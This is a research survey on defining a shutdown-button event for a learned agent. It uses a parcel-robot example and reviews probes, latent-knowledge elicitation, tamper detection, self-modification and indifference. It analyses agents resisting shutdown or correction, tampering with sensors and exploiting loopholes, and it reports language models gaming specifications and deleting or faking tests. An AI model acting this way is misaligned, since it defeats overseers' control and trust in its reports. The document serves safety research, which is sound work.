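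*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and choose some actions at random. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the hidden states. An agent can achieve such a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals refer only to observations, an agent can be optimal without having learned the underlying world. To use the extended theorem to ask about presses, the designers would therefore need a goal that already refers to a press and an agent that handles such goals well.

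Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, studies agents that bet on what they will observe after a series of actions. If two histories call for opposite bets, an agent that remembers both in the same way must lose some of them. Suppose the wire is intact in one history and cut in the other, and the agent bets on whether a button press will produce a log entry. A log entry is at least 90% likely in one case and at most 10% likely in the other. If the agent confuses such cases in 5% of the tests, Nayebi's theorem implies that its average score falls at least 2.2% short of the best possible. If it confuses them in only one test in 10,000, the theorem guarantees a shortfall of only about 0.004%, so a good score gives little assurance that the agent can tell a cut wire from an intact one.

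These bets reveal an agent's predictions about future observations. Nayebi notes that different hidden processes can produce the same observable behaviour on every goal up to a given length, and that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test. Under stricter conditions, two agents that make almost perfect bets and remember nothing unnecessary must divide their histories in the same way, although they may label the divisions differently. The designers would still have to work out which label, if any, means that somebody pressed the button.

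## What could fix the event in a learned model?

To tie the modelled event to a learned model, designers could define the shutdown input by hand and let the agent learn the rest, or train a small detector on the model's internal activity. They could also train the model to report what it represents, or choose an event that any good model must contain in some form.

### An input that the designers define by hand

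*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) divides the world outside the agent's computing core into two variables at each time step. I_t is the signal from an input terminal, and X_t is the rest of the environment. The agent records them separately and learns a separate function to predict each. The designers define I_t as the digital signal the core receives, so they never have to search for it in the learned model. For the parcel robot, I_t would be the bits that arrive by radio, and the 500 learned numbers would describe X_t.

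Holtman's earlier paper, *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, uses hand-written functions that show whether the button is still up, has just gone down or went down earlier. A learning agent would replace the true probabilities of events with estimates from experience but keep these functions. The proofs assume the functions are correct. Holtman accepts that sensors can fail or mislead the agent, but leaves that problem out of the paper.

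Designers can fix what the robot counts as the shutdown event by defining the input by hand, provided they accept the received signal as the event. The robot would still miss a shutdown command if the transmitter's battery were dead. A cryptographic signature could show who sent a signal, but it wouldn't prevent this failure because no signal would arrive.

If the robot sees only part of its environment, the designers also need a way to interpret its learned states. Holtman gives them a function that reads predicted sensor values out of a learned state. These values must match the real ones, both now and after any action the agent might take. This requirement fixes the meaning of "radio signal" in the model, though the rest of the state may be almost a black box.

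But labelling the signal doesn't stop the learned part from representing the same information elsewhere. I_t is only the signal, so the terminal belongs to X_t, and Holtman warns that an agent might take the terminal apart for scrap metal. An accurate model may also represent the core's input hardware, which the agent could have observed or read about in its design documents. X_t would then include the register where the signal arrives.

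A second copy of the signal could bring back the motive to block the button. Holtman's agent plans as if the signal will keep its present value, so a future stop signal shouldn't affect its plans. But if the parcel robot has always halted after a stop signal, its records can't show whether the wheels stopped because the robot commanded them to or because the register contained a stop signal. If the model learns the second explanation, the robot will predict that its wheels stop after a press no matter what it commands. It would then give up as many as 18 parcels to keep the button up, as a robot with no compensation would.

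Holtman describes a similar error, in which a simulated copy of the computing core drives the model's wheels instead of the action the planner is considering. Such a model can match every past observation. Holtman expects a preference for compact models to rule it out in most cases, especially if the agent has sometimes acted at random. That seems reasonable for ordinary actions, but here the robot would have to move at random after being told to stop. The designers wouldn't want that near people, so they would need to collect the data in a simulator or an empty warehouse.

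### A probe on the model's internal activity

To name the press itself, or the attempt to press, the designers have to find it among the learned numbers. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's internal activity as its input. A linear probe for the parcel robot would calculate

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₅₀₀h₅₀₀ + b

where h₁ to h₅₀₀ are the learned numbers. Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that recorded presses get high scores and other moments get low ones. The designers then freeze the probe and choose a threshold above which a score counts as a press.

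This works only if the network represents a press in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. Language models often represent facts this way. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites work on "quirky" models, which researchers train to answer wrongly in certain contexts. Linear probes could recover the correct answers from these models' internal activity even when the models answered wrongly.

The probe must also keep working in conditions that its training data didn't cover, and recent evidence on this is mixed. *Legible Failures* (2026) tests probes that detect when a language model has mixed up which detail in its prompt belongs to which entity. The researchers froze each probe, then changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interfering material. Under each change, the probe was still a better guide to errors than the model's own confidence in all six models, with a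 mean advantage of 0.100. With two changes at once, it kept an advantage in five. These results are encouraging, but a probe can beat a model's own confidence and still be too inaccurate for a stop button.

A frozen probe can also do well on one new task and badly on the next. *Online Reasoning Calibration* (2026) uses probes to decide when a language model can cut its reasoning short. It compares a frozen probe with two versions that keep learning during use, on five tests that none of them had trained on:

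| Test | Error, frozen probe | Error, first updating probe | Error, second updating probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.8% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 27% | 30% | 21% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 0% | 5.6% | 0% |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The updating probes mostly saved more computation, but they didn't reliably reduce errors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes on Google's Gemini models work poorly on long texts and many-turn conversations. A robot's records of a working day would also be long.

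None of these tests involved a stop button, but the figures give an idea of how much such errors could matter. Suppose a probe missed 27% of presses, and every press also cut the power to the motors. By the earlier formula, the robot would give up to 5.7 parcels to prevent presses, compared with 0.2 if the probe missed only 1%.

False alarms matter more when presses are rare. Suppose that somebody presses the button in one shift in 1,000, and that the probe misses a tenth of presses and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other shifts. Over 10,000 shifts, it would catch nine of the ten presses and halt the robot about 100 times when nobody had pressed the button. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the probe would miss more presses.

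A probe can also find a pattern that correlates with a fact but has no effect on what the model does. *MechELK* (2026) therefore adds a causal check, which keeps only the internal features that affect whether the model expresses the fact. Many features that were strongly active alongside the right answer did not cause it. The method does 7.1% better on average than a similar probe without the check and, on a benchmark of deceptive scenarios, 13.8% better than an older method that looks for consistent answers.

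The parcel robot's designers could run a similar check by changing a candidate variable inside the network and seeing how the predictions change. If the variable represents only the log entry, raising it should change the predicted log but not the predicted camera image. But if the network uses one variable for the finger, the voltage and the log, all three predictions will change together, and the designers can't tell from the check which of the three the variable will track when they no longer change together.

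### A reporter that translates and one that simulates a person

Designers could also train the model to answer the question "Has somebody pressed the button?" It is difficult to get the model to answer from what it represents rather than from what its trainers would believe, a problem Christiano and colleagues call eliciting latent knowledge.

In their example, the network that predicts camera images helps guard a diamond in a building called the SmartVault. The designers add a second output, the reporter, which shares the network's internal computation and answers questions about the diamond. They train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answers, hoping it will also answer correctly in cases that people can't follow.

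Training could produce either of two reporters. A "direct translator" converts the network's internal state into human terms. For example, if the network represents what is at each point in space, the translator finds the point that contains the diamond and reports whether that point is inside the vault. A "human simulator" reports what a person would believe after watching the predicted video. As long as people are right about every training case, both reporters give the same answers and get the same training score. If a thief takes the diamond and fools the camera, only the translator reports that the diamond is gone.

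Training favours the simulator when the labels contain mistakes. Suppose a supervisor in the office labels 1,000 shifts by reading a log that is missing two presses. A perfect simulator would match all 1,000 labels, but a perfect translator would match only 998.

The parcel robot's designers are better placed than the owners of the diamond, because they can stand beside the pillar, cut the wire themselves, forge some log entries and label every case correctly. A reporter that simulates a supervisor in the office would then fail in training, but one that simulates somebody watching the pillar on camera would still pass unless the designers also staged cases that fooled the camera. Christiano and colleagues recommend using many independent sensors but don't want to depend on them, because a sufficiently capable system might find plans that fool every sensor.

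In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues wrote their report, offered prizes for solutions. *ELK prize results* describes one proposal, which was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the network's internal state. A human simulator considers only what a person could see, so its answers should vary less. But a reporter can imitate this variation by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among possible stories that fit what the person saw.

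For the parcel robot, a silent shift has a 2.4% chance of hiding a press. A translator would answer "yes" for the shifts that did hide one, while the cheating reporter would answer "yes" for a random 2.4% of silent shifts. The cheating reporter's answers would vary as much as the translator's, but they would be no use for deciding when to stop.

### Tests of whether a model can expose false readings

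Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) studied part of this problem experimentally in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. They built four text datasets in which each example has several measurements meant to show whether an event happened. In the trusted examples, the measurements are always right. In the others, the measurements sometimes all indicate that the event happened when it didn't, and the training data don't label these cases.

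One set consists of short computer programs about a diamond in a vault. The measurements check whether the vault's contents shine like a diamond, are as hard as one and print the word "Diamond". In some programs, a robber removes the diamond while other lines of code fake all three results. Each version of this set has 5,000 trusted training examples and 20,000 others, a tenth of which are fake successes.

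The researchers first trained a language model to predict the measurements, then tried to turn it into a detector that scores real successes higher than fake ones. They evaluated the detector by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen real success scores higher than a randomly chosen fake. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

One of their methods would suit the parcel robot well. When measurements disagree, something has probably interfered with at least one of them. The researchers trained a probe to tell such examples from trusted ones, then used it to look for interference in examples where every measurement showed success. The robot's designers could train a probe on shifts when the camera, voltage and log disagree. They would mainly use it to find presses that did not show up in any reading, the reverse of the fake successes in the benchmark.

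Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs. On a set of stories about an AI with a profit target, the probe for interference did best but was far from perfect, even though a detector trained on the true answers was almost perfect. The model could therefore learn to tell real successes from fake ones, but the techniques couldn't get it to do so without the answers. On a dataset about whether code is correct, the new techniques did worse than the baselines. The models tested were far smaller than the leading ones of 2026, and Roger and colleagues describe several of the datasets as artificial.

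Another approach is to look for unusual causes instead of asking direct questions. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes finding the normal explanation for a reading, such as the diamond appearing safe on camera, and then testing whether that explanation still holds in new cases. For the robot, an empty log normally means nobody touched the button. If the log stayed empty because somebody had cut the wire, the detector should flag the different explanation, even if it had never been trained on cut wires.

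Results with this approach depend heavily on the model and the task. EleutherAI, a research group, trained language models to answer accurately when the prompt mentioned Alice and to follow an unreliable rule when it mentioned Bob. A simple detector separated the two kinds of behaviour with an average AUROC of 0.95. In a follow-up with a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, detection was much worse on tasks other than arithmetic. Johnston and colleagues tried many detectors and found none that worked across all models and tasks (*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, 2025).

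*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) reports a method that detects hidden triggers, deliberately misleading inputs and inputs unlike the training data. The method can also tell several unusual mechanisms apart within one model. That would help the robot's designers, because a new coat of paint on the floor might be as unusual as a cut wire, and a robot that counted every anomaly as a press would halt when the floor was repainted.

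Other recent methods again rely on reports. *Split Personality Training* trains a second personality inside the model to reveal what the model knows, while two earlier methods train separate networks to interpret a model's internal activity. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model under evaluators of varying quality, tells it how good each one is, and asks it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. The robot might similarly be trained under supervisors who had only the log, then under others who also had a voltmeter or a camera. An ideal supervisor would know about every press, but the robot might learn to imagine a supervisor with just one more camera, who could still be fooled.

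The tests of these methods have also been fairly easy so far. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested techniques for extracting hidden knowledge on models not built to resist them.

### An event that another model must also contain

Probes and reporters both need the robot's model to contain the event in some form. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one model's latent variable must be a function of another's. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe the same two things, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables, Λᴬ and Λᴮ. The theorem assumes:

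- Agreement: both agents assign the same probabilities to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
- Mediation: in each agent's model, X₁ and X₂ are independent once the value of the latent variable is known.

Alice can then be sure that Λᴬ is a function of Λᴮ, whatever latent variable Bob uses, if and only if her own variable meets one more condition:

- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to determine Λᴬ, and so is X₂ alone.

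Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that satisfies both the mediation and redundancy conditions a natural latent. Their example is the temperature of a gas. Measuring any sizeable part of the gas gives the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the fine details of one part provide no information about those of a distant part.

Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable. Mediation would hold, since X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. Λᴬ must therefore be a function of X₁ and, by the same argument, of X₂. Redundancy is also sufficient. X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's variable, so that variable must contain any information they share. This includes the value of Λᴬ, because each observation contains it.

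The result also holds approximately:

H(Λᴬ | Λᴮ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero for a known fact and one bit for a fair coin toss. The left side is the uncertainty that remains about Alice's variable after learning Bob's. On the right, ε_med measures how far the observations are from being independent given Bob's variable, and ε_red is the most uncertainty about Alice's variable that can remain after seeing only one observation.

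Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a biased coin. Somebody tosses it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes which side was more common in each batch. The two results nearly always agree, so ε_red is only about 0.058 bits. The batches are independent given the coin's bias, so ε_med is zero. By the theorem, anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side was more common in the first batch.

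### Does a button press qualify?

Let the designers be Alice and the robot be Bob. Alice's variable is whether somebody pressed the button. X₁ is a yes-or-no reading from a camera on the pillar, and X₂ is whether a radio signal arrives. If both readings are always right, a press is an exact natural latent. Any variable in Bob's model that fully explains why the camera and the radio agree must then contain the information about whether the button was pressed. This partly addresses the worry that a network might predict well without registering presses.

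Suppose the radio again loses a tenth of the signals, while the camera stays perfect. With a 0.2 chance of a press, somebody who sees only the radio has an average uncertainty of 0.136 bits about whether a press happened, so the bound is 0.27 bits if ε_med is zero. The uncertainty before anybody looks at either reading is 0.72 bits, so the theorem guarantees that the robot's variable contains information about presses. But the bound alone would still allow a variable that left the chance of a press at 50% in 27% of shifts, and those shifts could include two thirds of all presses.

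When presses are rare, even a few false alarms can make the guarantee almost useless. If somebody presses in 1% of shifts, the initial uncertainty is only 0.081 bits. Suppose the radio never misses a press but gives a false alarm in 5% of the other shifts. The bound is then 0.078 bits, so a variable that carried almost no information about presses could satisfy it. The coin example's bound of 0.12 bits exceeds the initial uncertainty here, so any variable would satisfy it.

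Mediation also takes some care, because raw camera images and radio recordings have much more in common than a press, such as the time of day and the weather. The designers can avoid most of this by using simple yes-or-no readings, since the theorem doesn't require X₁ and X₂ to include everything the robot observes. Even then, a storm might both darken the camera image and disturb the radio, so errors in the two readings would tend to occur together.

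A deliberate attempt to stop the robot fits the conditions less well than a button press does. The radio signal is the same whether a supervisor presses the button or a trolley rolls into it, so nobody can tell from the signal alone whether the press was deliberate. The designers would need two separate readings that each show intent, perhaps a spoken order and a clear view of the supervisor's hand.

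The theorem also doesn't distinguish between a finger, a voltage and a log entry if they always occur together. Each is then a natural latent over the other two, and knowing one means knowing the others. If somebody cuts the wire, the finger and the log no longer match, and a press stops being an exact natural latent over those two readings.

The designers could avoid this problem by choosing their observations to suit the link they want to name. Suppose two cameras on opposite sides of the pillar each give a reading for a finger on the button, and the records include some presses with the wire cut. Both readings still match the finger, so the finger is a natural latent over them, but the log entry isn't. The designers can then test any variable they find with a probe by checking whether the two readings are independent given that variable. If the variable tracks only the log, the readings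 will still be correlated among the shifts with no log entry, because some of those shifts included a press with the wire cut. The variable therefore fails the test.

Passing the test wouldn't prove that the variable means "finger on the button", because a variable that also contained the weather would pass. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. They cite signs that different neural networks develop similar internal representations as support for the general idea, but they don't test the theorem on a trained network. The parcel robot's designers could learn from the theorem that there is something to look for, but they would still need labelled presses and a probe to find it.

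## Would an agent change what counts as the event?

Suppose the labelled presses and the probe succeed in making the modelled event match real presses of the red button on the robot's first day. The match may not last, because the robot can act on the button, the radio and its own computer. Four kinds of change could make the modelled event differ from the one the designers intended. The table shows how the 2015 formula affects the robot's motive for each, assuming the robot halts only when it registers a signal.

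| What changes | Example | Effect of indifference |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's code or model | The robot deletes a signal from the set Press | No motive to delete it, and none to keep it |
| The physical set-up | A different person takes over the button | No motive to make presses rarer or more common, but a motive to have them fall on bad shifts |
| The sensor | The robot feeds itself a false signal | The same motive to have signals fall on bad shifts, and none to keep reception accurate |
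| The treatment of unclear cases | The robot decides whether a faint signal was a press | A motive to choose the more profitable answer, if the robot knows how the shift is going |

### Judging a new definition by the old one

There is a general argument that an agent would leave its definitions alone. An agent that cares about delivering parcels can foresee that it will deliver fewer if it rewrites its goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turn this argument into a theorem in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their model, every action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of any utility function to use from the next step on. This overstates what a real agent could do, so the reassuring result also covers agents with fewer opportunities to change their goals.

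They compare three kinds of agent. A "hedonistic" agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then. An "ignorant" agent uses its present function, but predicts its later choices as if editing that function would not affect them. A "realistic" agent also uses its present function, but correctly predicts how the edit will change its behaviour.

Suppose the parcel robot could add slow mornings to the set Press. Without that edit, it would deliver 150 parcels on half its shifts and 50 on the other half, for an average value of 100. Slow mornings occur only on the 50-parcel shifts. If the robot registered a slow morning as a press, it would halt and deliver only 10 parcels.

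| Robot | Utility function it uses | Value it expects after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | New | 150 |
| Ignorant | Present | 100 |
| Realistic | Present | 80 |

The hedonistic robot expects 150 because the new definition counts every shift without a press as a good one, and the compensation raises shifts with a press to the same level. It could do even better by adopting a function that returns the highest possible score whatever happens. Everitt and colleagues prove that this is an optimal choice for any hedonistic agent. In their example, a chess program finds a bug in its text interface and types a command that permanently sets its utility to 1.

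The ignorant robot sees no difference between editing and not editing, so it might make the edit by accident or to save a second. The realistic robot refuses because it predicts that the edit would make it halt on half its shifts without anyone pressing anything.

The theorem shows that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later version of itself that it actually chooses will also act optimally by the original utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* had already shown that an optimal agent need not rewrite its utility function, assuming it makes an edit only for a definite gain. The 2016 theorem does not require that assumption, so it holds even when the agent breaks ties at random.

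### Why the theorem doesn't quite fit the robot

The theorem requires modification independence, which means that the agent's utility and its predictions about the world may depend on what happens but not on the agent's edits to its own code. The 2015 formula doesn't meet this condition if the robot can edit its code, because the compensation depends on what the robot will do after a press, and an edit can change that.

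Suppose the robot could save enough time to deliver half a parcel more by deleting the code that checks for a signal. It would then keep working after every press, which U_S values at zero. If nobody presses, it delivers 100.5 parcels. If somebody does, the compensation rises from 90 to 100.5 to make up for the lost shutdown utility. Both branches are worth 100.5, up from 100, so the robot makes the edit.

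The robot would therefore degrade its ability to recognise a press for a small gain. Soares and colleagues similarly conclude that an agent that rewrites its own source code would accept no inconvenience to preserve its shutdown behaviour. The robot does have a reason to refuse the edit about slow mornings, because that edit loses parcels on shifts without a press. So the formula discourages the robot from halting too often, but not from ignoring people who want it to halt.

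The designers could instead fix the compensation at what an unedited robot would need, which is 90. If the robot then deleted the check, a press would be worth only 90, and the robot's expected utility would be 0.8 × 100.5 + 0.2 × 90 = 98.4. That is less than 100, so the robot would keep the check. But if a fault later left the robot unable to halt, a press would still be worth only 90, and the robot would have a reason to prevent one. The designers would also have to distinguish edits from ordinary actions, which is hard when a robot can damage its own computer by driving into a shelf. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent already knows which of its actions modify it, an assumption they hope to relax.

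Armstrong and O'Rourke notice a related weakness in their own correction for moving an agent from one reward to another. It isn't stable, because an agent that deleted it would neither gain nor lose expected reward. They suggest cancelling slightly less than all of the new reward. If the parcel robot kept a hundredth of its shutdown utility, a press followed by a proper halt would be worth 100.1, and a press it ignored would be worth 100. With a 0.2 chance of a press, the ability to halt would be worth 0.02 parcels to the robot. That is enough to break a tie but not to outweigh the half parcel it saves by deleting the check. Keeping some shutdown utility also gives the robot a slight reason to provoke presses.

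### A definition that people can still correct

A robot that protects its definition also protects any mistakes in it. Suppose the designers realise that Press should include the supervisor's commands from the office. A realistic robot foresees that the update will make it halt on shifts that its current function counts as having no press. With the earlier figures for office commands, it would give up to 5.3 parcels to block the update. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their realistic agents resist this kind of correction.

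A later paper, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019), looks for designs without this drawback. It studies agents that can interfere with how people reward them. In one example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its makers want diamonds, but its reward function initially favours rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two tiles that change what rocks and diamonds are worth.

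A standard learning agent makes both rocks and diamonds valuable and collects everything. A second design judges plans by its current reward function and considers how a change to that function would affect its later choices. It avoids the user and gathers rocks. The third design also judges plans by its current function, but plans as if that function will never change. It has no reason to avoid the user or step on the tiles, so the user corrects it in passing and it gathers diamonds.

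The third agent closely resembles the ignorant agent of 2016. The earlier paper treats that agent's unawareness of edits as a fault because the agent might damage itself, while in the later paper it is useful because people can correct the agent. The choice depends on whether the designers worry more about accidental damage to the definition or about being unable to change it. For a stop button, being able to change the definition seems more important, since the designers can keep a backup.

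This solution also assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If staff can read the robot's list of stop signals, and trust a robot with a longer list, the robot has a reason to lengthen the list just to gain their trust. Another assumption is that today's reward for a future outcome doesn't depend on tomorrow's reward function. The designers would break this assumption if they defined a press as "whatever the probe registers at the time". The robot could then gain by altering the probe, just as the hedonistic robot gains by adding slow mornings. The designers should instead define a press as what today's probe would register.

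Even a frozen probe can fail if the model underneath it keeps learning. Everitt and colleagues give the example of two models that store the same belief, 90% confidence in one state, as (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). If an agent switched from one model to the other, a reward function that reads these numbers would encourage the opposite behaviour, even though the world hadn't changed. An agent that foresees this may try to stop its model from changing. An agent that ignores future changes has no such motive, but its probe might classify an empty room as a press after an update.

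### Buttons and the people who press them

The theorem concerns changes inside the agent, but the robot can also change what causes the signal without changing its own code. Suppose the present supervisor presses the button on 20% of good shifts and 20% of bad ones. A colleague would press it on 40% of bad shifts and never on good ones, which also comes to 20% overall. With the colleague at the button, five eighths of the shifts without a press are good, and the robot's value rises from 100 to 112.5. The robot would therefore give up as much as 12.5 parcels to have the colleague take over.

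Indifference creates this motive. In the coin example, it leads the agent to build an arm to press its own button. Soares and colleagues add that an agent that can't reach the button might commit itself to act destructively after every poor result, so that people will press the button.

Suppose somebody puts a second button on another wall, a dummy connected to nothing. If the people who use it would otherwise have pressed the red one, the robot neither gains nor loses, and has no reason to tell them that the button is fake. If they would otherwise have cut the power on 5% of the shifts without a press, the dummy is worth up to 4.5 parcels to the robot, at least until they notice that the robot is still moving.

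The designers could extend the indifference to other parts of the set-up. Holtman gives a procedure for making an agent indifferent to several chosen variables in its world model, and notes that there is always some way to do this. At the extreme, the designers could remove everything the agent values, which would make it indifferent to everything and useless. Less drastically, they could make the parcel robot indifferent to who holds the button. It would then stop campaigning for the colleague, but it would also have no reason to object if a careless person took over.

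### The delusion box

Everitt and colleagues noted in 2016 that their theorem doesn't prevent an agent from changing what it perceives. The chess program would not rewrite its own utility function, but it might alter the program that reports who won.

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies this possibility using an imaginary device called a delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's sensors. At each step, the agent can give the box a rule for changing the incoming observation or let the observation through unchanged.

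They argue that a reward-seeking agent will use the box to show itself the maximum reward of 1. If r is the average reward it could earn honestly, it will do this once its confidence that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.8, the threshold is about 83%. They make similar arguments for an agent that wants to reach a goal defined by its observations, and for one that wants to predict its observations correctly. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has a reason to leave the box alone, because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself.

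Suppose the parcel robot's normal utility depends on the count from its barcode scanner, and it fakes a count of 1,000. The 2015 formula then raises the compensation to 990, so the robot remains indifferent to a press. Whether it can still receive a stop signal depends on how much it has to fake. Ring and Orseau point out that their reward-seeker can replace only the reward and still receive everything else, whereas the goal-seeker and the predictor have to blind themselves. A robot that fakes only the scanner count will still receive the signal, but one that replaces all its observations may not.

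The box also gives the robot an easy way to arrange presses. It can show itself a stop signal on every bad shift, which leaves only the good ones in the average. This raises its value from 100 to 150, so it would give up as many as 50 parcels to be able to do it.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment change the agent's code. In a simplified case, the best reward-seeking agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact. Compensation would remove part of this motive in the parcel robot, since it would lose nothing from a press. But compensation would not cover a repair to the scanner, so the robot would still have a reason to resist the engineer who came to fix it, in order to protect its 1,000 imaginary parcels.

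### A reason to keep the sensors honest

In one of Hibbard's examples of utility defined on a learned model, the agent scores a point whenever its action matches a hidden variable. It can infer this variable from its observations, but the environment departs from its usual pattern on 1% of steps. If the agent faked its observations, it would miss these departures and guess less accurately, so it does not tamper with its sensors. It would not have this reason in a completely predictable environment, because an agent that has learned the pattern no longer needs to observe it.

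The parcel robot has a similar reason to keep an accurate count of its parcels, if its utility depends on how many it actually delivers. It has a weaker reason to keep an accurate record of presses, because when the modelled event is the hidden press, the robot loses utility from false alarms but not from misses, as the earlier calculation showed. The two subagents in the 2024 design have a stronger reason, because each expects to lose utility from errors in reading the button.

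Defining utility on the model also makes the model's quality more important. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. Similarly, a robot that mistakes the stop button for a light switch can go wrong even without a delusion box.

It can also be unclear whether an agent has tampered with a sensor. The 2019 analysis defines tampering as a change that takes the link between the world and the observation outside its intended range. Turning a camera usually keeps the link within that range, while taping a picture over the lens does not. But the designers have to specify the range, so a robot that parks where a shelf weakens its radio reception may or may not be tampering with its receiver.

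### Settling unclear cases

Suppose the receiver picks up a faint signal that might be a press or interference. The robot has nothing to decide if the definition of Press gives an exact signal strength, but if the definition is only "a signal from the button", the robot may have some choice about whether the signal counts as a press.

Before the shift begins, the choice makes no difference to the robot, because working and halting are both worth 100, so any small advantage can decide it. If the robot could deliver a fifth of a parcel in the minute it would take to check where a faint signal came from, it would skip the check and treat the signal as noise.

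Later in the shift, the robot may know whether the shift is good or bad. On a good shift, it does better to classify the faint signal as noise and deliver 150 parcels. On a bad one, it does better to classify it as a press and collect 100 instead of 50. The two branches have equal value on average but not on each shift, so if the compensation stays at 90, choosing between them at this point raises the robot's average on shifts with a faint signal from 100 to 125.

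An indicator function can remove this freedom. If the designers assign the faint signal a probability of 0.5, the robot has to weigh both possibilities and gains nothing by relabelling it. The designers must then assign a probability to every kind of unclear case, including kinds nobody has thought of.

The designers could also let the robot learn what they mean by a press. In the 2019 paper's version of this approach, called direct learning, the right answer is a fact about the user that the agent can't change. The agent's only incentive is to make the evidence about that fact more informative, so the robot would ask about a faint signal instead of choosing the label that gives it more reward. But the designers would have to specify how their replies relate to what they mean, because the robot can't learn this from experience. If they got this wrong, the robot might dismiss a genuine correction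 as uninformative. Everitt and colleagues also warn that an agent seeking information might forcibly interrogate people.

### Does a definition invite a search for exceptions?

Soares and colleagues give a reason to distrust definitions in general. Suppose an agent would gain by deceiving its programmers, so the programmers add a penalty for deception. The agent then has a reason to look for unusual ways of influencing their beliefs that the definition of "deception" doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues consider it a mistake to build a system that runs this search, even if the search is likely to fail. They compare adding the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

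The argument applies fully to a robot without compensation. If the robot gets a reward of only 10 when the button is pressed, it would benefit from finding a way for people to press the button without it counting as a press. It might look for a loophole about gloves, or about who is authorised to press the button.

Compensation removes this particular motive. The robot loses parcels only from stops outside the definition, so it would rather have more kinds of stop count as presses and has no reason to look for exceptions. In this respect, a compensated event is much safer than a penalised one.

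However, the robot still has a reason to look for unusual ways to make its bad shifts fit the definition. If the designers notice the mechanical arm and rule that presses by the robot don't count, the robot could pay a passer-by to press the button. If they also exclude presses by anyone it has paid, it could drive alarmingly on bad days until the supervisor pressed the button without being asked. Like the penalty for deception, each new exclusion leaves the robot with something to gain by getting round it. The designers would do better to remove the gain, perhaps with counterfactuals like those in the 2024 design.

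The robot could similarly search for loopholes in the definition of shutdown. If U_S rewards a low reading on a power meter, the robot has a reason to tamper with the meter after the shutdown button is pressed.

### How trained models treat loose wording

Experiments on language models give some evidence about unclear cases. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, told models to keep as many objects as possible but comply with the user's requests. The user then asked for "some". In 318 of 480 trials, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct handed over exactly one object, even when it had 10,000. When the researchers asked it separately how many the user wanted, it always correctly answered more than one.

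In another test, models played a card game with a rule of the form "A and B or C", which has two readings. The researchers swapped the payouts between trials so that a model with a fixed reading would gain nothing on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often, though far from always, chose whichever reading earned it more points. When the rule had only one possible result, the model followed it in 93% of trials.

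Not every model behaved this way. GPT-4o and several others gave away more than one object, and reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek R1 generally didn't exploit the loopholes. The models that did exploit them had a conflicting goal in their instructions. An indifferent robot has no such conflict over an ordinary press, so these results are most relevant where indifference fails, as with a faint signal on a bad shift. The results show that a system can understand what a person meant and still act on a different reading.

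*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes a larger set of tests, with newer models and automatically scored goals. In each of its eight settings, a model could score well by doing something its users didn't intend. All the frontier models tested did this at least some of the time in most of the settings. In one, a model short of its sales quota could record a colleague's sale as its own. In another, a customer-service model was supposed to send every customer a link for rating the conversation, and the researchers measured whether it left out the link more often when the customer was hostile. The incentive to do so resembles the robot's motive to have presses fall on bad shifts, since both agents can improve their average by choosing which cases count.

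Some models interfere with the check itself. In *SysAdmin* (2026), one deleted a test script it had failed to pass, and another built a fake program to satisfy the tests.

Training seems to be part of the cause. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and found that the rate of exploitation rose by 32% to 170%. The increase was much larger on coding tasks, which were common in the training, than on other tasks. None of these models had a compensation term, so the results don't show how often an indifferent agent would exploit its definition of a press. But they suggest that designers can't rely on careful wording alone, because explicitly telling a model not to exploit a particular feature of its task greatly reduced the exploitation but didn't eliminate it.

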